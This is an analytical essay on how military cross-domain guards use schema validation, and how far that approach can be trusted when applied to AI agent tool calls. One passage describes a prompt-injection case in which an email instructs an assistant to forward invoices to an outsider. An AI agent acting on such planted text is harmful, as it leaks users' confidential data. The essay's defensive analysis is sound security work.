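# Format Allowlisting and Schema Validation as a Basis for Trust in Guards, from Military Messages to AI Tool Calls

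## What guards do and what a format check can establish

In computer security, a guard is a trusted component between two networks with different security rules. It inspects each message sent from one network to the other and passes, changes or blocks it according to fixed rules. Engineers built the first guards in the late 1970s to move some information out of classified military systems without exposing the rest.

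Some guards have earned considerable trust in this role, including Radiant Mercury, a US guard for formatted military messages. One explanation is that the messages are so rigid. Each has a few fields, each field has a limited set of legal values, and a machine can check them all. If that is why the guards work, they should do much worse with ordinary prose. The explanation now matters outside defence because developers can also require AI agents to use rigid formats, and they want to know how much trust that justifies.

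### Separate networks and the traffic between them

Governments grade information by the harm its disclosure could do. On the scale in *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions*, disclosing Confidential information could cause injury, Secret "exceptionally serious injury" and Top Secret "exceptionally grave injury". The simplest way to enforce such a scale is to give each grade its own network and admit only people cleared for everything on it. According to *Security Guards for the Future Web* (Reed, Bryson and colleagues, 2004), a project report from the research organisation MITRE, US agencies historically did this, and the officials who approve such systems at first allowed no connections between the networks. The alternative is a single system that holds every grade and controls who may see what. By 2004 attempts to merge the US networks had failed, and the Australian Signals Directorate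 (2019), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, still knew of no authorised system of that kind in Australia when it revised its guidance in 2021.

Each separate network is a security domain, which is a set of systems and users under one security policy. A Secret network is a domain, and so is an isolated part of it that only one country's citizens may use. Where two domains meet, specialists call the more sensitive one the high side and the other the low side.

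Organisations installed guards because they had a continuing operational need to share data between otherwise isolated networks. A ship's position on a Secret network helps an allied navy only if it reaches that navy, and planners on the Secret network need data from outside. Without a connection, people carry files across on removable media. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that this still bridges the gap between the networks, often with less inspection than a proper connection would have given.

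Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, describes a guard as a trusted gateway that mediates transfers between two information systems under different security policies. Officials now more often use the term "cross-domain solution", and many of them mean more than the filter between the two systems. In its latest guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks designers to think about whole flows of data and rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate risk. The NCSC addresses any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer greatly from one, which could include many companies, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) directs readers to its cross-domain rules when at least one of the systems is Secret or Top Secret.

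A guard's job depends on which way data is moving. When data moves from high to low, the main danger is that a secret gets out, for example when someone attaches the wrong file or an insider hides data inside a harmless-looking one. The guard can block such a message or sanitize it, which means removing or altering the parts that the recipient is not allowed to see, such as by rounding a position to the nearest degree. When data moves from low to high, the main danger is that harmful content gets in, such as a file that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. The two dangers can also combine. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the threat of an attacker on the low side who sends malicious software up to the high side so that it will leak data back down through the return path.

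In both directions, the agency wants everything blocked by default except known good data. Format allowlisting applies that rule to message formats, so the guard passes messages that match an approved format and rejects all others. To automate this check, the guard needs a schema, a machine-readable definition of which fields a message may contain and which values each may take. A schema can limit one field to three permitted words and leave another open to free text, meaning natural language or otherwise unrestricted characters.

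The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a list of forbidden words, the obvious tool for checking free text, will not by itself stop anyone who is deliberately smuggling data out. Such a list misses anything its author did not foresee. An allowlist instead rejects harmless messages that nobody thought to describe, and military users have mostly preferred that error, at least where a leak does more harm than a delay.

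None of this shows that a particular guard works. Evidence that it does is called assurance. The entry for *security assurance* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes one definition as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim holds. Under another, an implementation must be shown to function correctly, protect against mistakes, and resist deliberate penetration or bypass. A guard with fifty filters that no one has examined has many features but very little assurance. Shirey's entry for "high-assurance guard" consists of a former US Army chief information officer's description of it as "an oxymoron" and a caution to define the term before using it.

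Rigid formats ought to help here because they are simpler to check. A checker for short messages with fixed fields is a small program that an evaluator can hope to understand completely, whereas a checker for word-processor documents has to handle embedded images, revision histories, macros and files inside files. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the more complex the data, the harder it is to gain confidence in the process that checks it, and the greater the risk of a leak or an infection.

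### One message, four properties

Confidence in the checker is one thing, and what a successful check tells anybody about the message is another. Take a made-up position report from a navy ship:

`POSREP/SHIP-07/36.1N/005.4W/1430Z`

The schema requires five fields separated by slashes. The first must be the word POSREP, and the second must be one of twenty ship names. The third must be a latitude of at most 90 degrees, the fourth a longitude of at most 180 degrees, and the fifth a time on the 24-hour clock.

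A message *parses* if software can split it into its parts. With its latitude changed to `96.1N`, the report still parses, since it has five fields in the right places. To be *valid*, it must also conform to the schema. No latitude exceeds 90, so the guard rejects the report as invalid.

The original report is valid, but suppose the recipient is a coalition partner and SHIP-07 is on a mission that the partner must not learn about. The message is then not *releasable* to this recipient, even though every field is legal. The schema cannot detect this, because it covers ships in general and the secret concerns this ship, this week. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore asks for both validation against a schema of expected traffic and approval for release, either through conformance to the security policy or from a knowledgeable reviewer. For fixed-format messages, it also recommends a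 classification field that the guard can compare with the destination. This comparison catches many errors, but not a wrong classification entered by the sender, because the wrong marking is still well-formed.

Suppose the mission is over and the partner is allowed to have the ship's position, but the operator typed 36.1 instead of 39.1. The report parses, is valid and is releasable, but it is false. The same would be true if an intruder had forged the whole report. For an order, the corresponding question is whether the sender had the authority to give it, so the fourth property is best described as *true or authorized*. Largely for this reason, Shirey distinguishes validating, which establishes that a construct is sound and is what a format check does, from verifying, which tests whether a fact is true.

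Passing one of the four tests is evidence of passing another only to the extent that someone has designed the schema to connect them. The tests are not successive levels, each harder to pass than the last. True messages are often the least releasable, which is why people use guards, and a note about the lunch menu is releasable to the partner even though it is not a valid position report.

### The claim about format checks

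A designer can build that connection by cutting the list of twenty ships to the six whose positions the partner already receives, and by limiting the coordinates to the area of a joint exercise. Nearly every message the schema then accepts is one the partner is allowed to have.

Let *V* be the set of messages that the schema admits and *R* the set that this recipient may receive. A format check establishes that a message belongs to *V*, so the leaks it cannot catch are the messages in *V* but outside *R*. If *V* lies inside *R*, no such messages exist, and passing the check proves that a message is releasable, provided that the checker works and nobody can bypass it. The same reasoning holds for traffic in the other direction, with *R* as the set of messages that are safe to admit.

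If the report gains a sixth field, for remarks of up to 200 characters, an officer can type "rejoining submarine Thursday" and the report will still be valid. *V* grows far more than *R*, because it now takes in almost every short sentence in English. For the new field, validity establishes only that the remark is no more than 200 characters long.

A format check gives strong assurance only when nearly all messages that fit the schema are also messages that may be released. If this is right, much of the credit for a trusted guard belongs to the kind of traffic it handles and to the people who wrote the schema, and the same guard would lose most of its value if used for email.

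Reed and colleagues found that some products on the market in 2004 automatically checked highly formatted text against machine-readable rules, while products that moved web pages into a repository relied on people to decide what to let through. They hoped to make web content checkable by machine through XML, a notation that wraps each piece of data in a named label. But they added that designers would first have to constrain the XML schemas sufficiently. Labeling a field "remarks", for example, does not restrict what someone can write in it.

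That evidence is only suggestive, since people may have reviewed web pages because the technology was new and the approving officials were cautious. Trust in older guards may also have come from the protections around the format check, including hardened operating systems, one-way hardware, independent testing and restrictions on who could touch the machine. The Australian Signals Directorate treats architecture and assurance as principles equal in importance to filtering, and holds that if any one of the three fails, the whole system is probably no longer secure. On that view, some kinds of trust require a tight schema, but a tight schema is not enough by itself to establish any kind of trust.

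The claim also has two weaknesses. First, *R* changes over time. When SHIP-07 goes back on its secret mission on Tuesday, the schema that fitted on Monday allows one ship too many. Second, an insider who controls which messages go out and when can use individually harmless messages to carry a secret, for example by reporting at an even minute for "yes" and an odd minute for "no". The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that with complex data types a cross-domain system can only reduce the capacity of such hidden channels. The amount by which a tight schema reduces it can be calculated.

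### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model outputs its next request. An office agent might read a mailbox, look up a customer and send a reply without anyone approving the individual steps.

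Each request for an action is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and named arguments, such as `send_email` with values for `to`, `subject` and `body`. The developer declares the tools beforehand, with a schema for the arguments. Constrained decoding can enforce a schema during generation by letting the model choose only output that keeps the call valid. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a worked example from the software company Temporal, the program forces the model to call a tool named `submit_verdict`. The content-moderation decision therefore always arrives as a well-formed record rather than as prose that other software must parse, but the decision can still be wrong.

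Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that gets the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. It is possible because the model receives its user's requests and the material it is working on as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts carry authority. Suppose an incoming email tells the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the model complies, it produces a call to `send_email` with a well-formed address, a subject and a body. The call parses and is valid against the schema, but the invoices are not releasable to that address and nobody with authority asked for them to be sent.

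An AI agent that holds confidential material, reads text from strangers and sends requests outward is open to the same two-way attack as a classified network. An outsider can send in text, rather than malicious software, that makes the agent send secrets out. A checker between the model and its tools is in the same position as a guard, and the `body` field of a tool call corresponds to the remarks field of a military message.

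Developers already write such checkers. The open-source file *content review.rs*, on docs.rs, scans messages to services like Slack for personal data before the call runs, and holds payments at or above a set amount until a person approves them. Unlike a military guard, it defaults to allowing kinds of action it does not recognise. Other checks may well catch those actions, but a guard that let through unfamiliar formats would not be doing format allowlisting.

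The analogy between guarded messages and tool calls may fail when the call takes effect. A guard judges whether information can be released to a recipient, but a tool call also causes an action. For example, a `pay` tool might accept only payees from a list of approved suppliers and amounts under a limit. A valid call would disclose almost nothing, yet it could be fraudulent or pay an invoice that the company settled last week. Paying twice does harm, while sending a partner the same ship's position twice does little. Whether a payment is authorized depends on who asked for it and what has already happened, and the fields contain neither. A schema tight enough to make every valid call releasable can therefore still accept unauthorized payments.

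The extent of this difference is debatable, because some guarded traffic also causes actions. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions cross-domain systems that protect critical infrastructure, where integrity can matter more than secrecy, and a message into an industrial control system may open a valve. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the new British guidance covers calls to services in other environments through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other. Designers of those connections already face the problem of authorized action. However, guards such as Radiant Mercury earned their reputation chiefly by controlling the release of information, so that reputation is evidence about tool calls only to the extent that the danger is disclosing information.

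## Radiant Mercury and the formatted tactical message

Radiant Mercury began in 1992 as a US Navy project on command ships and aircraft carriers, according to Nextgov's *Lockheed Wins $45 Million Award for Continued Cross Domain Software Support* (2014). The defence company Lockheed Martin developed and still supports it. The guard usually takes reports from a highly classified network, removes whatever users of a less classified network may not see, and forwards the rest without human review.

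According to the U.S. Navy's *Tactical Command System* (2014), a budget document, the guard's purpose is to "sanitize, downgrade, guard, and transliterate formatted data". Downgrading a message lowers its classification, and transliterating it converts it from one format to another. The document states that the system also handles unformatted data, but through a separate Information Review Process.

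The guard spread beyond the first ships. Lockheed Martin (2009) counted 483 systems in the field. Lockheed Martin (2010) reported that the newest version could process hundreds of data formats. By 2014 the Navy counted more than 420 sites, and the customers included the Army's programme for tracking friendly forces, the Missile Defense Agency and several intelligence agencies. Lockheed Martin (2015) announced two contracts worth up to $90 million over five years, and Naval Air Systems Command's *P-8A Cross Domain Solution* (2017) concerned a version for a maritime patrol aircraft. In April 2026 the Navy planned to raise the ceiling of Lockheed Martin's support contract by up to $30 million, according to NIWC Pacific's *Sole Source Contract Modification for Radiant Mercury CDS Support by Lockheed Martin* (2026).

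Officials have kept buying the guard for more than thirty years, which is good evidence that they trust it but much weaker evidence that it deserves their trust. The purchases do not show how often a secret got through, and the guard's owners would have good reason to keep that figure private.

### A patent that closely matches the guard

*Automatic information sanitizer* (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002), a patent application, describes in detail a software design for such a guard, which edits classified messages so that people with lower clearances can receive part of them. The application never mentions Radiant Mercury, so the connection has to come from other documents.

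Lockheed Martin is the assignee of the resulting patent, Brown, Marso and Savage's *Automatic information sanitizer* (2007). The parser's name is more specific evidence. The inventors call it the Message Analysis and Generation module, or MAG, and a companion Lockheed Martin patent, Marso and Hawkins's *Message parser and formatter* (2004), covers the same module. Mittrick and Moss, two Army researchers who worked with an actual Radiant Mercury guard, use the same name for that guard's parser in *Synchronization of Unique Identifiers Across Security Domains* (2009). The Navy's budget document also lists improvements to the MAG among the plans for Radiant Mercury. Another Lockheed Martin patent, Schwartz, Tolley and colleagues' *Information aggregation, processing and distribution system* (2008), repeats much of the 2002 text almost word for word and calls the design the "Radiant Sanitizer/Guard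 subsystem".

Judging by the Army and Navy documents, the patent application and the guard very likely share a parser. None of the documents states that the other stages match, and a patent can cover variants that its owner never builds. The application is therefore best treated as a close match to the guard's design, and the guard on any particular ship may differ from it in some details.

### How a report passes through the design

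Brown and colleagues wanted to replace human reviewers, who differed in how they applied the rules and were too slow for reports a commander needed within minutes. They also wanted to improve on earlier automatic systems, which could only send or hold a whole message, so a single protected code name could keep a long and useful report from everyone. Their design removes the code name and sends the rest.

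The software assembles the incoming pieces into a complete message. The parser then looks up the external format specification, which is the schema for that kind of message. Following the specification, it isolates a line of the report, checks the line, splits it into fields, and checks each field, splitting a field further if required. A specification can set the field separators, the minimum and maximum length of each field, and the characters it may contain. The software thus turns a string of text into a list of labelled values, such as a time and a position.

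The specifications are stored in tables outside the program, so technicians can add a message format by adding a table, without rewriting or recompiling the software. Marso and Hawkins cite not having to recertify the software as a further advantage. This is convenient for a guard that handles hundreds of formats, but it also means that much of the security depends on tables that the people who examined the program may never have seen.

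Those tables can be loose. According to Brown and colleagues, most of the settings in a specification are optional, and the parser typically skips the corresponding check when one is left out. They also suggest editing the specification when a source system breaks the format rules. An operator with a queue of rejected reports could therefore relax the schema until the reports pass, and the guard would still be allowlisting formats, but with a less strict list.

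Once the parser has finished, the software makes a copy of the message for each group of recipients with the same access. The inventors' example of a group is all the Tomahawk missile ships on one channel. The software then applies each group's sanitizing rules to its copy. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. The condition might be that a field exists, that it contains a certain string, that a number exceeds some value, or that a position lies inside an area. The action might delete a field, round a number, replace a value or send the message to an operator. Operators can also have the software search the whole message for forbidden words.

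An operator can write a deletion rule by listing the fields to delete, or by listing the fields to keep and having the software delete everything else. Both rules give the same results until somebody adds a field to the format. The first rule then lets the new field through, while the second deletes it, so only the second is an allowlist.

The edited message then goes to a separate component, the output guard, which checks it against its own release constraint rules without editing it. These rules test whether the sanitizing worked, whether the classification markings are correct, whether the header and body have the right format, and whether this channel may carry a message at this level. If the message passes, a component called the downgrader moves it to the outgoing side, and a communications module sends it in the format the recipient's system uses.

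### One contact report, and one mistake

A contact report records that a sensor has detected a ship or aircraft. Suppose that a Top Secret network produces such reports about merchant ships, and that a patrol vessel on a Secret network needs them. The patrol vessel may know where the ships are, but not which sensor found them or how precise that sensor is. In this invented example, the report has six fields:

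| Field | Top Secret report | Sanitizing rule | Secret report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | TOP SECRET | Replace with SECRET | SECRET |
| Ship | TANKER-22 | Keep | TANKER-22 |
| Position | 36.1437N 005.3521W | Round to a tenth of a degree | 36.1N 005.4W |
| Time | 1432Z | Round to ten minutes | 1430Z |
| Sensor | SENSOR-K | If the value is SENSOR-K, delete the field | (no field) |
| Remarks | Second detection by the new array | Delete all free text | (no field) |

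The guard rounds the position instead of deleting it because the patrol vessel needs it. Four decimal places would reveal that the sensor can locate a ship to within a few metres. Rounding to a tenth of a degree, which is six nautical miles of latitude, still leaves the position close enough for a search.

The rule for the sensor field is flawed because it names only SENSOR-K, the one sensor that existed when the operator wrote it. A year later SENSOR-M enters service, and a technician adds it to the list of legal values in the format specification, but nobody updates the sanitizing rule. The next report names SENSOR-M and is valid. The software leaves the sensor field unchanged because it does not contain SENSOR-K, so the edited report is marked Secret but contains the name of a Top Secret sensor.

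The output guard stops the report because the release constraint rules forbid any sensor field in a message on the Secret channel. If the rules had repeated the original condition and checked only for SENSOR-K, the guard would have released the report.

How much a second set of rules helps therefore depends on how likely it is to contain the same mistake. Let *S* be the event that the sanitizing rules leave a secret in a message, and *G* the event that the output guard fails to notice. The probability of a leak is

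P(leak) = P(*S*) × P(*G* given *S*).

If sanitizing fails once in 1,000 messages and the guard misses one failure in 100, one message in 100,000 leaks. If both authors misunderstood the security policy in the same way, the guard misses every failure of that kind, and the rate goes back to one in 1,000.

Brown and colleagues' design reduces this risk only partly. Operators write the two sets of rules separately but derive both from the same written guidance on what each recipient may see. If the guidance omits SENSOR-M, both sets may well omit it too. The design also does not require different people to write the two sets. A fault in the parser could defeat both stages if the output guard uses the same parser to find the fields.

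The inventors add two-person control, under which one person proposes a change to the rules and another must approve it. This protects against typing errors and against a single insider who quietly deletes the rule about sensors. It does little if the approver trusts a colleague and approves the change without checking it, or if both people hold the same mistaken belief about what is secret. The strongest argument for the arrangement is probably that anyone who wants to deliberately weaken the rules has to recruit an accomplice or fool a colleague for the sanitizing rules, and again for the release rules.

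### When Brown and colleagues expect automation to work

The inventors claim only that in "some cases" the nature of the data lets their software sanitize messages quickly and properly. They write that this is especially true when the formats are well defined and controlled, the software can simply delete the free text, and people have a good understanding of the rules that link the fields to a classification.

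The condition that formats "contain free text fields" is oddly worded, because free text is hardly an advantage. The most sensible reading is that any free text should be in its own fields, where the software can find it. A remark in a remarks field is easier to remove than one that an officer has put in the field for the ship's name.

The guard's rules depend on a well-defined format. A program can't delete a sensor's name from a message until a specification fixes where the name appears. The format must also be controlled, so that no source can change it without telling the people who run the guard. Suppose a source swaps the fields for a ship's course and speed. The number 20 is valid both as a course in degrees and as a speed in knots, so the message still passes validation, but software meant to round the speed now rounds the course and releases the exact speed.

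The software does not have to understand free text if it can delete it. A human reader can easily see that the remark about the new array in the example is secret, but a program that deletes every remark will remove it without recognising this. The program will also remove harmless remarks, including one that says the crew is asking for help. Commanders may accept that loss for a stream of ship positions, but deletion is no use for an email or an intelligence assessment, because the free text is the content they need to send.

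Meeting the condition on classification rules depends more on people than on formats. Brown and colleagues assume that the sensitivity of a contact report depends on the information in its fields, so changing the fields can lower its classification. An operator can turn "exact positions from this sensor are Top Secret" into a rule, but nobody can do the same with "release nothing that would embarrass an ally", because even a rigid message format cannot make up for a policy that the organisation has not worked out.

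All three conditions help keep *V*, the set of messages the schema admits, inside *R*, the set the recipient is allowed to receive. For a sanitizing guard, the relevant *V* is the set of messages that can leave. Deleting free text and rounding numbers shrinks this set, and operators can use clear classification rules to determine which messages belong in *R*. Incoming messages can be much more varied, and can include secrets and informal remarks, as long as the output is tightly limited.

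Brown and colleagues also argue that a computer can be trusted because it performs the same task the same way every time and does not get distracted. This is true, and it matters when traffic is heavy, but a computer applies a wrong rule just as consistently. If a faulty rule fails to remove a sensor's name, the name leaks in every report until somebody notices, whereas a tired reviewer who forgets to remove it leaks it in only one.

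### Ship tracks and identifier requests

*Info on Ships Is Now Available to the SECRET-Level Warfighter* (2006), an article in the US National Security Agency (NSA) internal newsletter SIDtoday, describes a case that fits these conditions well. Merchant ships and other vessels over 300 tons broadcast their identity, position, course, speed, destination and cargo over the Automatic Identification System, and the NSA collected these signals. According to the article, the agency had 1.2 million such records a day, which the Navy and the Coast Guard wanted on networks cleared only for Secret. Before release, the agency had to remove anything that hinted at how it had obtained the data.

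That volume is about fourteen records a second. If a reviewer needed only ten seconds for each, one day's records would take more than 3,300 hours to review, or over 400 people working eight-hour shifts. From 2005 Radiant Mercury reviewed the records and forwarded the results almost in real time.

The case was favourable for reasons that had little to do with the format's rigidity. The ships were already broadcasting their data to anyone with a receiver, and the secret was how the NSA collected it. The records did contain some free text, because crews type in their own destinations, but a text field is much less dangerous when the people who fill it in do not know the secret. A tanker's crew does not know the NSA's collection methods and could not have revealed them.

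*SIDtoday* reports the volume and speed, but no error rate. The article is good evidence that the guard made releasing this data practical, but only weak evidence that it made no mistakes. Nobody could have checked more than a small sample of 1.2 million records a day by hand.

Mittrick and Moss worked on a much smaller kind of message. The US military wanted every unit and post in its force structure to have an identifier that was unique across all networks, classified or not. Each identifier has 64 bits, and the first 32 form a "seed" that a central server on the unclassified network hands out. When somebody on the Secret network needs a seed, the Secret server has to send a request from high to low.

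The designers made the request almost empty. Apart from the standard wrapping of a web request, it needs to contain only the Secret server's account number. Radiant Mercury inspects each packet and passes it if it fits the schema. If any part does not fit, it blocks and logs the packet. The account number is a 64-bit identifier, so if the schema accepted any 64-bit value, an insider could hide eight characters of text in each request. If the schema accepts only the Secret server's number, every request has the same content and can reveal little more than when someone asked for a seed.

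The claim about formats is strongest here, because a designer could make nearly every valid message releasable. But the same project also needed a riskier channel. Whenever the unclassified server changed its records, it sent the Secret server a database command written in XML. The Secret server decoded the command, ran it on its own copy of the records, and reported success or failure back to the unclassified server. An intruder who took over the unclassified server could therefore corrupt the Secret copy with a well-formed command, and how much damage it could do would depend on which commands the schema allowed.

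The guard was also an awkward fit for this traffic. Mittrick and Moss explain that Radiant Mercury did not use a standard XML parser, so checking messages against a published XML schema was not simple. Technicians instead programmed the guard's own parser to pass the calls. This showed that the guard would accept good messages, but the project had yet to test whether it would reject bad ones. It had not reached that security testing in early 2009, almost three years after the laboratory installed the guard.

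### Errors that valid fields can hide

A wrong classification marking still passes a format check, and in this design it can also keep the sanitizing rules from running. Suppose an analyst marks a Top Secret report as Secret. If the sanitizing rules apply only to messages marked Top Secret, the report keeps its sensor field, and a release rule that relies on the marking will allow it through. Rules that delete the sensor field from every message, whatever its marking, avoid this problem, but they still fail when the secret is the presence of a particular ship, as it was with SHIP-07.

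The sanitizer can also make a true report false. Its rules can replace a value, correct a spelling or adjust a number by a fixed amount, and an operator who enters the wrong amount shifts every position by the same distance. The resulting reports are still valid and releasable, and the release constraint rules would probably pass them because those rules test for secrets and correct markings, not accuracy. Brown and colleagues name over-the-horizon weapon systems among the final users of contact reports, so such an error could be worse than a leak.

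A recipient can learn some secrets only by comparing several messages. Suppose TANKER-22 sails due north at 12 knots, the sensor reports its position every minute, and the guard rounds latitude to the nearest tenth of a degree. The recipient sees 36.1 until the ship passes 36.15, and 36.2 after that. When the value changes, the recipient knows that the ship crossed 36.15 within the last minute, which gives its latitude to within a fifth of a nautical mile instead of the six nautical miles that the rounding was supposed to leave. Rounding the time field does not help if the reports arrive as they happen. Operators could write a rule against this, because the rule language lets them store a value from one message and use it in another, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

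Images are the hardest case for the design. Brown and colleagues extend it to a military image format in which a single file can exceed two gigabytes, more memory than many tactical systems had at the time. Their software separates the file into "intelligible" parts, such as captions and coordinates, and "inscrutable" ones, such as the picture. It applies the sanitizing and release rules to the text and numbers and leaves the picture on the disk. A rule can still hold back an image based on its caption or coordinates. But if an analyst labels a photograph of a secret aircraft as an ordinary airfield, the guard will release it because every field it can read is valid.

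## Free text in messages, mail and documents

Free text poses the same problem for a guard as a photograph. Software can copy a sentence, count its characters and confirm that each is a letter, a digit or a space, but none of this establishes what a reader will learn from the sentence.

Take the contact report on TANKER-22 again, and let it keep its remarks field on the way to the patrol vessel. The schema allows 200 characters. The guard also searches the remark for forbidden words, including SECRET, AGENT, SOURCE, INTERCEPT, TELEPHONE and the name of every sensor. An analyst types:

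`CAPTAIN TOLD HIS WIFE LAST NIGHT HE WILL SKIP THE NEXT PORT`

The remark has 59 legal characters and no listed word, so it passes. But anyone who reads it will wonder how the analyst knows what a captain said to his wife, and the most likely answer is that somebody is listening to his calls. If the captain finds out, he will stop making the calls.

The operator can add WIFE to the list, but the next analyst may write that the captain's family expects him early, or that he rang home. Each new entry catches only a few of the vast number of possible wordings, and it also blocks harmless messages, such as one about a captain's wife who needs a doctor. A length limit does no better, because it can pass "HE RANG HOME", which reveals the source in 12 characters, and block a harmless 200-character message about the weather.

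Even a complete list of wordings would not solve the problem, because the same words can be secret one day and harmless another. If the captain had told the story over an open radio channel, the analyst could have repeated it to anyone. Whether the words are secret depends on how the analyst learned the story and what the reader already knows, and neither is in the text. The position of SHIP-07 was also secret only during its mission, but the operator could handle that by removing one name from a list of twenty, whereas nobody can list all the sentences that have become secret in a given week.

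### Delete, search, review or restrict

Deleting the text is the safest treatment, but it leaves nothing of an email worth delivering.

Searching for listed words keeps more of the message. *Knowledge Based Multi-Level Secure Network Technology* (1993) describes a fairly thorough version that Housman and Fuentez built for the US Air Force. Their software could delete a listed phrase, delete the whole sentence or paragraph around it, or replace it with another phrase. It also recognised listed words with simple typing errors or transposed letters, such as INTERCPET, though this doesn't help with synonyms. The amount deleted also matters. If WIFE is on the list and the software removes only that word, the patrol vessel's crew receives "CAPTAIN TOLD HIS LAST NIGHT HE WILL SKIP THE NEXT PORT", and any reader can guess the missing word. If the software removes the whole sentence, the crew loses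 the useful information that the tanker will skip the next port.

A human reviewer could rewrite the remark as "MAY SKIP NEXT PORT". People can use context that no list contains, but they are slow and make mistakes. Housman and Fuentez warned that the volume of intelligence can rise tenfold in a crisis, and that analysts working by hand would then delay or lose reports and might also let more secrets through. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that an official notice from that August blamed the US military's manual classification process for high error rates and frequent over-classification.

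The designer can instead replace the remarks field with a menu of stock phrases, such as MAY SKIP NEXT PORT, REQUESTS MEDICAL HELP and NO CHANGE. The field then has a short list of legal values, and the designer can examine all of them. However, the menu covers only situations the designer foresaw. If it has no phrase for a fire on deck, an analyst who needs to report one must use another channel or pick the closest phrase.

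A stock phrase can also do harm. If the captain told only his wife, MAY SKIP NEXT PORT exposes the source almost as surely as the original remark did. The menu prevents an analyst from adding a careless detail, but someone still has to decide whether to release the phrase that day.

### Fixed prompts and human screeners

The ACCAT Guard, an early US guard, relied on people to handle nearly all free text. It connected a more sensitive and a less sensitive computer over the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. According to Logicon's *FORSCOM Security Monitor (FSM) Computer Program Development Specification* (1981), it carried ordinary mail, database queries in a canonical form that the receiving computer could process, and database queries in English that the guard's staff translated by hand. A Security Watch Officer had to screen everything sent from the more sensitive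 computer to the less sensitive one.

After a round of tests, the designers asked for automatic downgrading to reduce the officer's workload, but only for "certain recognizable high side outputs". The planned successor, the FORSCOM Security Monitor, would let users at less sensitive sites log on to a Top Secret command system at US Army Forces Command. The monitor would hold a list of that system's prompts, the fixed text a computer prints when it is waiting for input. If the output exactly matched a prompt expected at that point in the session, the monitor would pass it straight to the user. All "variable data", including teleconferencing messages, would go to a human screener, who would view it one screen at a time, accept it and then confirm the decision.

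The designers also decided to limit the commands that low-side users could enter, so they did not rely on recognition alone even for the text that was easiest to recognise. Logicon gives security as the reason. Presumably an exact match provides less assurance if an outsider can influence what the computer prints.

Logicon intended the screener's software to be simple enough for a formal proof that nothing could pass to the lower level unless a person had viewed and approved it. Such a proof would give strong assurance about the procedure, but it would not cover the screener's judgement. A tired screener could approve the remark about the captain's wife, and the software would release it as specified.

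The specification records what the designers wanted before an exercise that would only simulate a hostile setting, so it doesn't show how well the monitor worked. It also dates from a time when no program could read English competently. But the designers had a strong motive to automate as much as they could, and they still limited automation to text they knew in advance, character for character.

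### The Rome Laboratory prototype

A decade later Housman and Fuentez tried to move that boundary with artificial intelligence. Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre, had hired their company to find out whether software could help analysts identify and sanitize Sensitive Compartmented Information. To see this intelligence, people need both a high clearance and admission to a particular compartment, usually because the source is delicate. Battlefield commanders needed some of the content but did not need to know its source.

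The company's engineers began by studying how people did the job. In November 1989 and May 1990 they visited two US Air Force centres in West Germany, and they modelled the work of one, the Tactical Fusion Center, partly because its procedures were already tightly constrained. Analysts there received both narrative and formatted reports. They applied written rules first, and when the rules did not cover a case, they weighed how sensitive the information was, how badly the recipient needed it and whether it had suitable "cover".

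Cover is a less sensitive source that could plausibly have produced the same information. If a reconnaissance aircraft was near TANKER-22 last night, the analyst can release the ship's position, because a reader will assume that the aircraft saw it. The aircraft would not provide cover for the captain's intention to skip a port, because it could not have observed that. To check for cover, the prototype's rules searched a table for units with similar sensors and tested whether one of them had been in the right area at the right time. The same report could therefore be releasable one day and not the next, depending on where those units had been.

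The engineers also needed software to read narrative messages and extract who did what, where, when, why and how many were involved. None of the commercial tools they surveyed met all the requirements. The most promising one, NL Builder, would have required the developers to supply the vocabulary and grammar. The engineers did find two suitable products for applying rules, after closely examining five of 25.

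The finished prototype accepted two kinds of formatted message, tactical reports and tactical electronic intelligence reports. A parser extracted the fields using a grammar for each format. Four sets of rules then determined who needed the information, how sensitive it was, whether cover existed and how to alter the message. The software filled in an output template, rounded numbers and deleted or replaced listed phrases. An analyst reviewed the result before release. The artificial intelligence worked mostly on fields that the format had already separated, and understanding narrative text remained an unsolved problem.

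In March 1993 the prototype passed its final tests at Rome Laboratory. It accepted several messages, sanitized them and sent them to a computer that stood in for the Air Force's guard. The tests showed that the functions worked. For example, an administrator could change a rule, resubmit a message and get a different result. Housman and Fuentez report no error rate, and they say they ran out of time to develop and test all the message sets that would have shown whether the rules were complete. This gap is serious because a missing rule let SENSOR-M past the sanitizer in the earlier example.

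They nevertheless planned to remove the people in stages. At first an analyst and a senior officer would both check each sanitized message, then only the officer. If the officer stopped rejecting messages, the software would release them without review. But if the officer approves 1,000 messages and finds no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level, assuming the officer never misses a leak.

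### Rebuilt files and trained classifiers

Guards can pass documents, but this does not solve the problem of free text. In 2004, Reed and colleagues described guards that already transferred unstructured data. One common technique is to rebuild the file. Software extracts the text and pictures from a document, discards everything else and writes a new file from what it kept. This removes macros and malformed structures that could be used to attack the reader's computer, as well as deleted paragraphs that the author did not know were still in the file. It is especially useful for traffic from low to high. But the technique keeps the visible sentences on purpose, so the remark about the captain's wife would still get through.

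Classifiers do assess what the sentences say, and the US State Department has the most impressive results. American agencies must declassify historically valuable records after 25 years unless a review finds grounds to exempt them. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning model that the department trained on reviewers' decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 to 1997. The model gave each cable from 1998 a score between 0 and 1. The department treated scores below 0.10 as decisions to declassify and scores above 0.90 as decisions to exempt, and sent the rest to reviewers.

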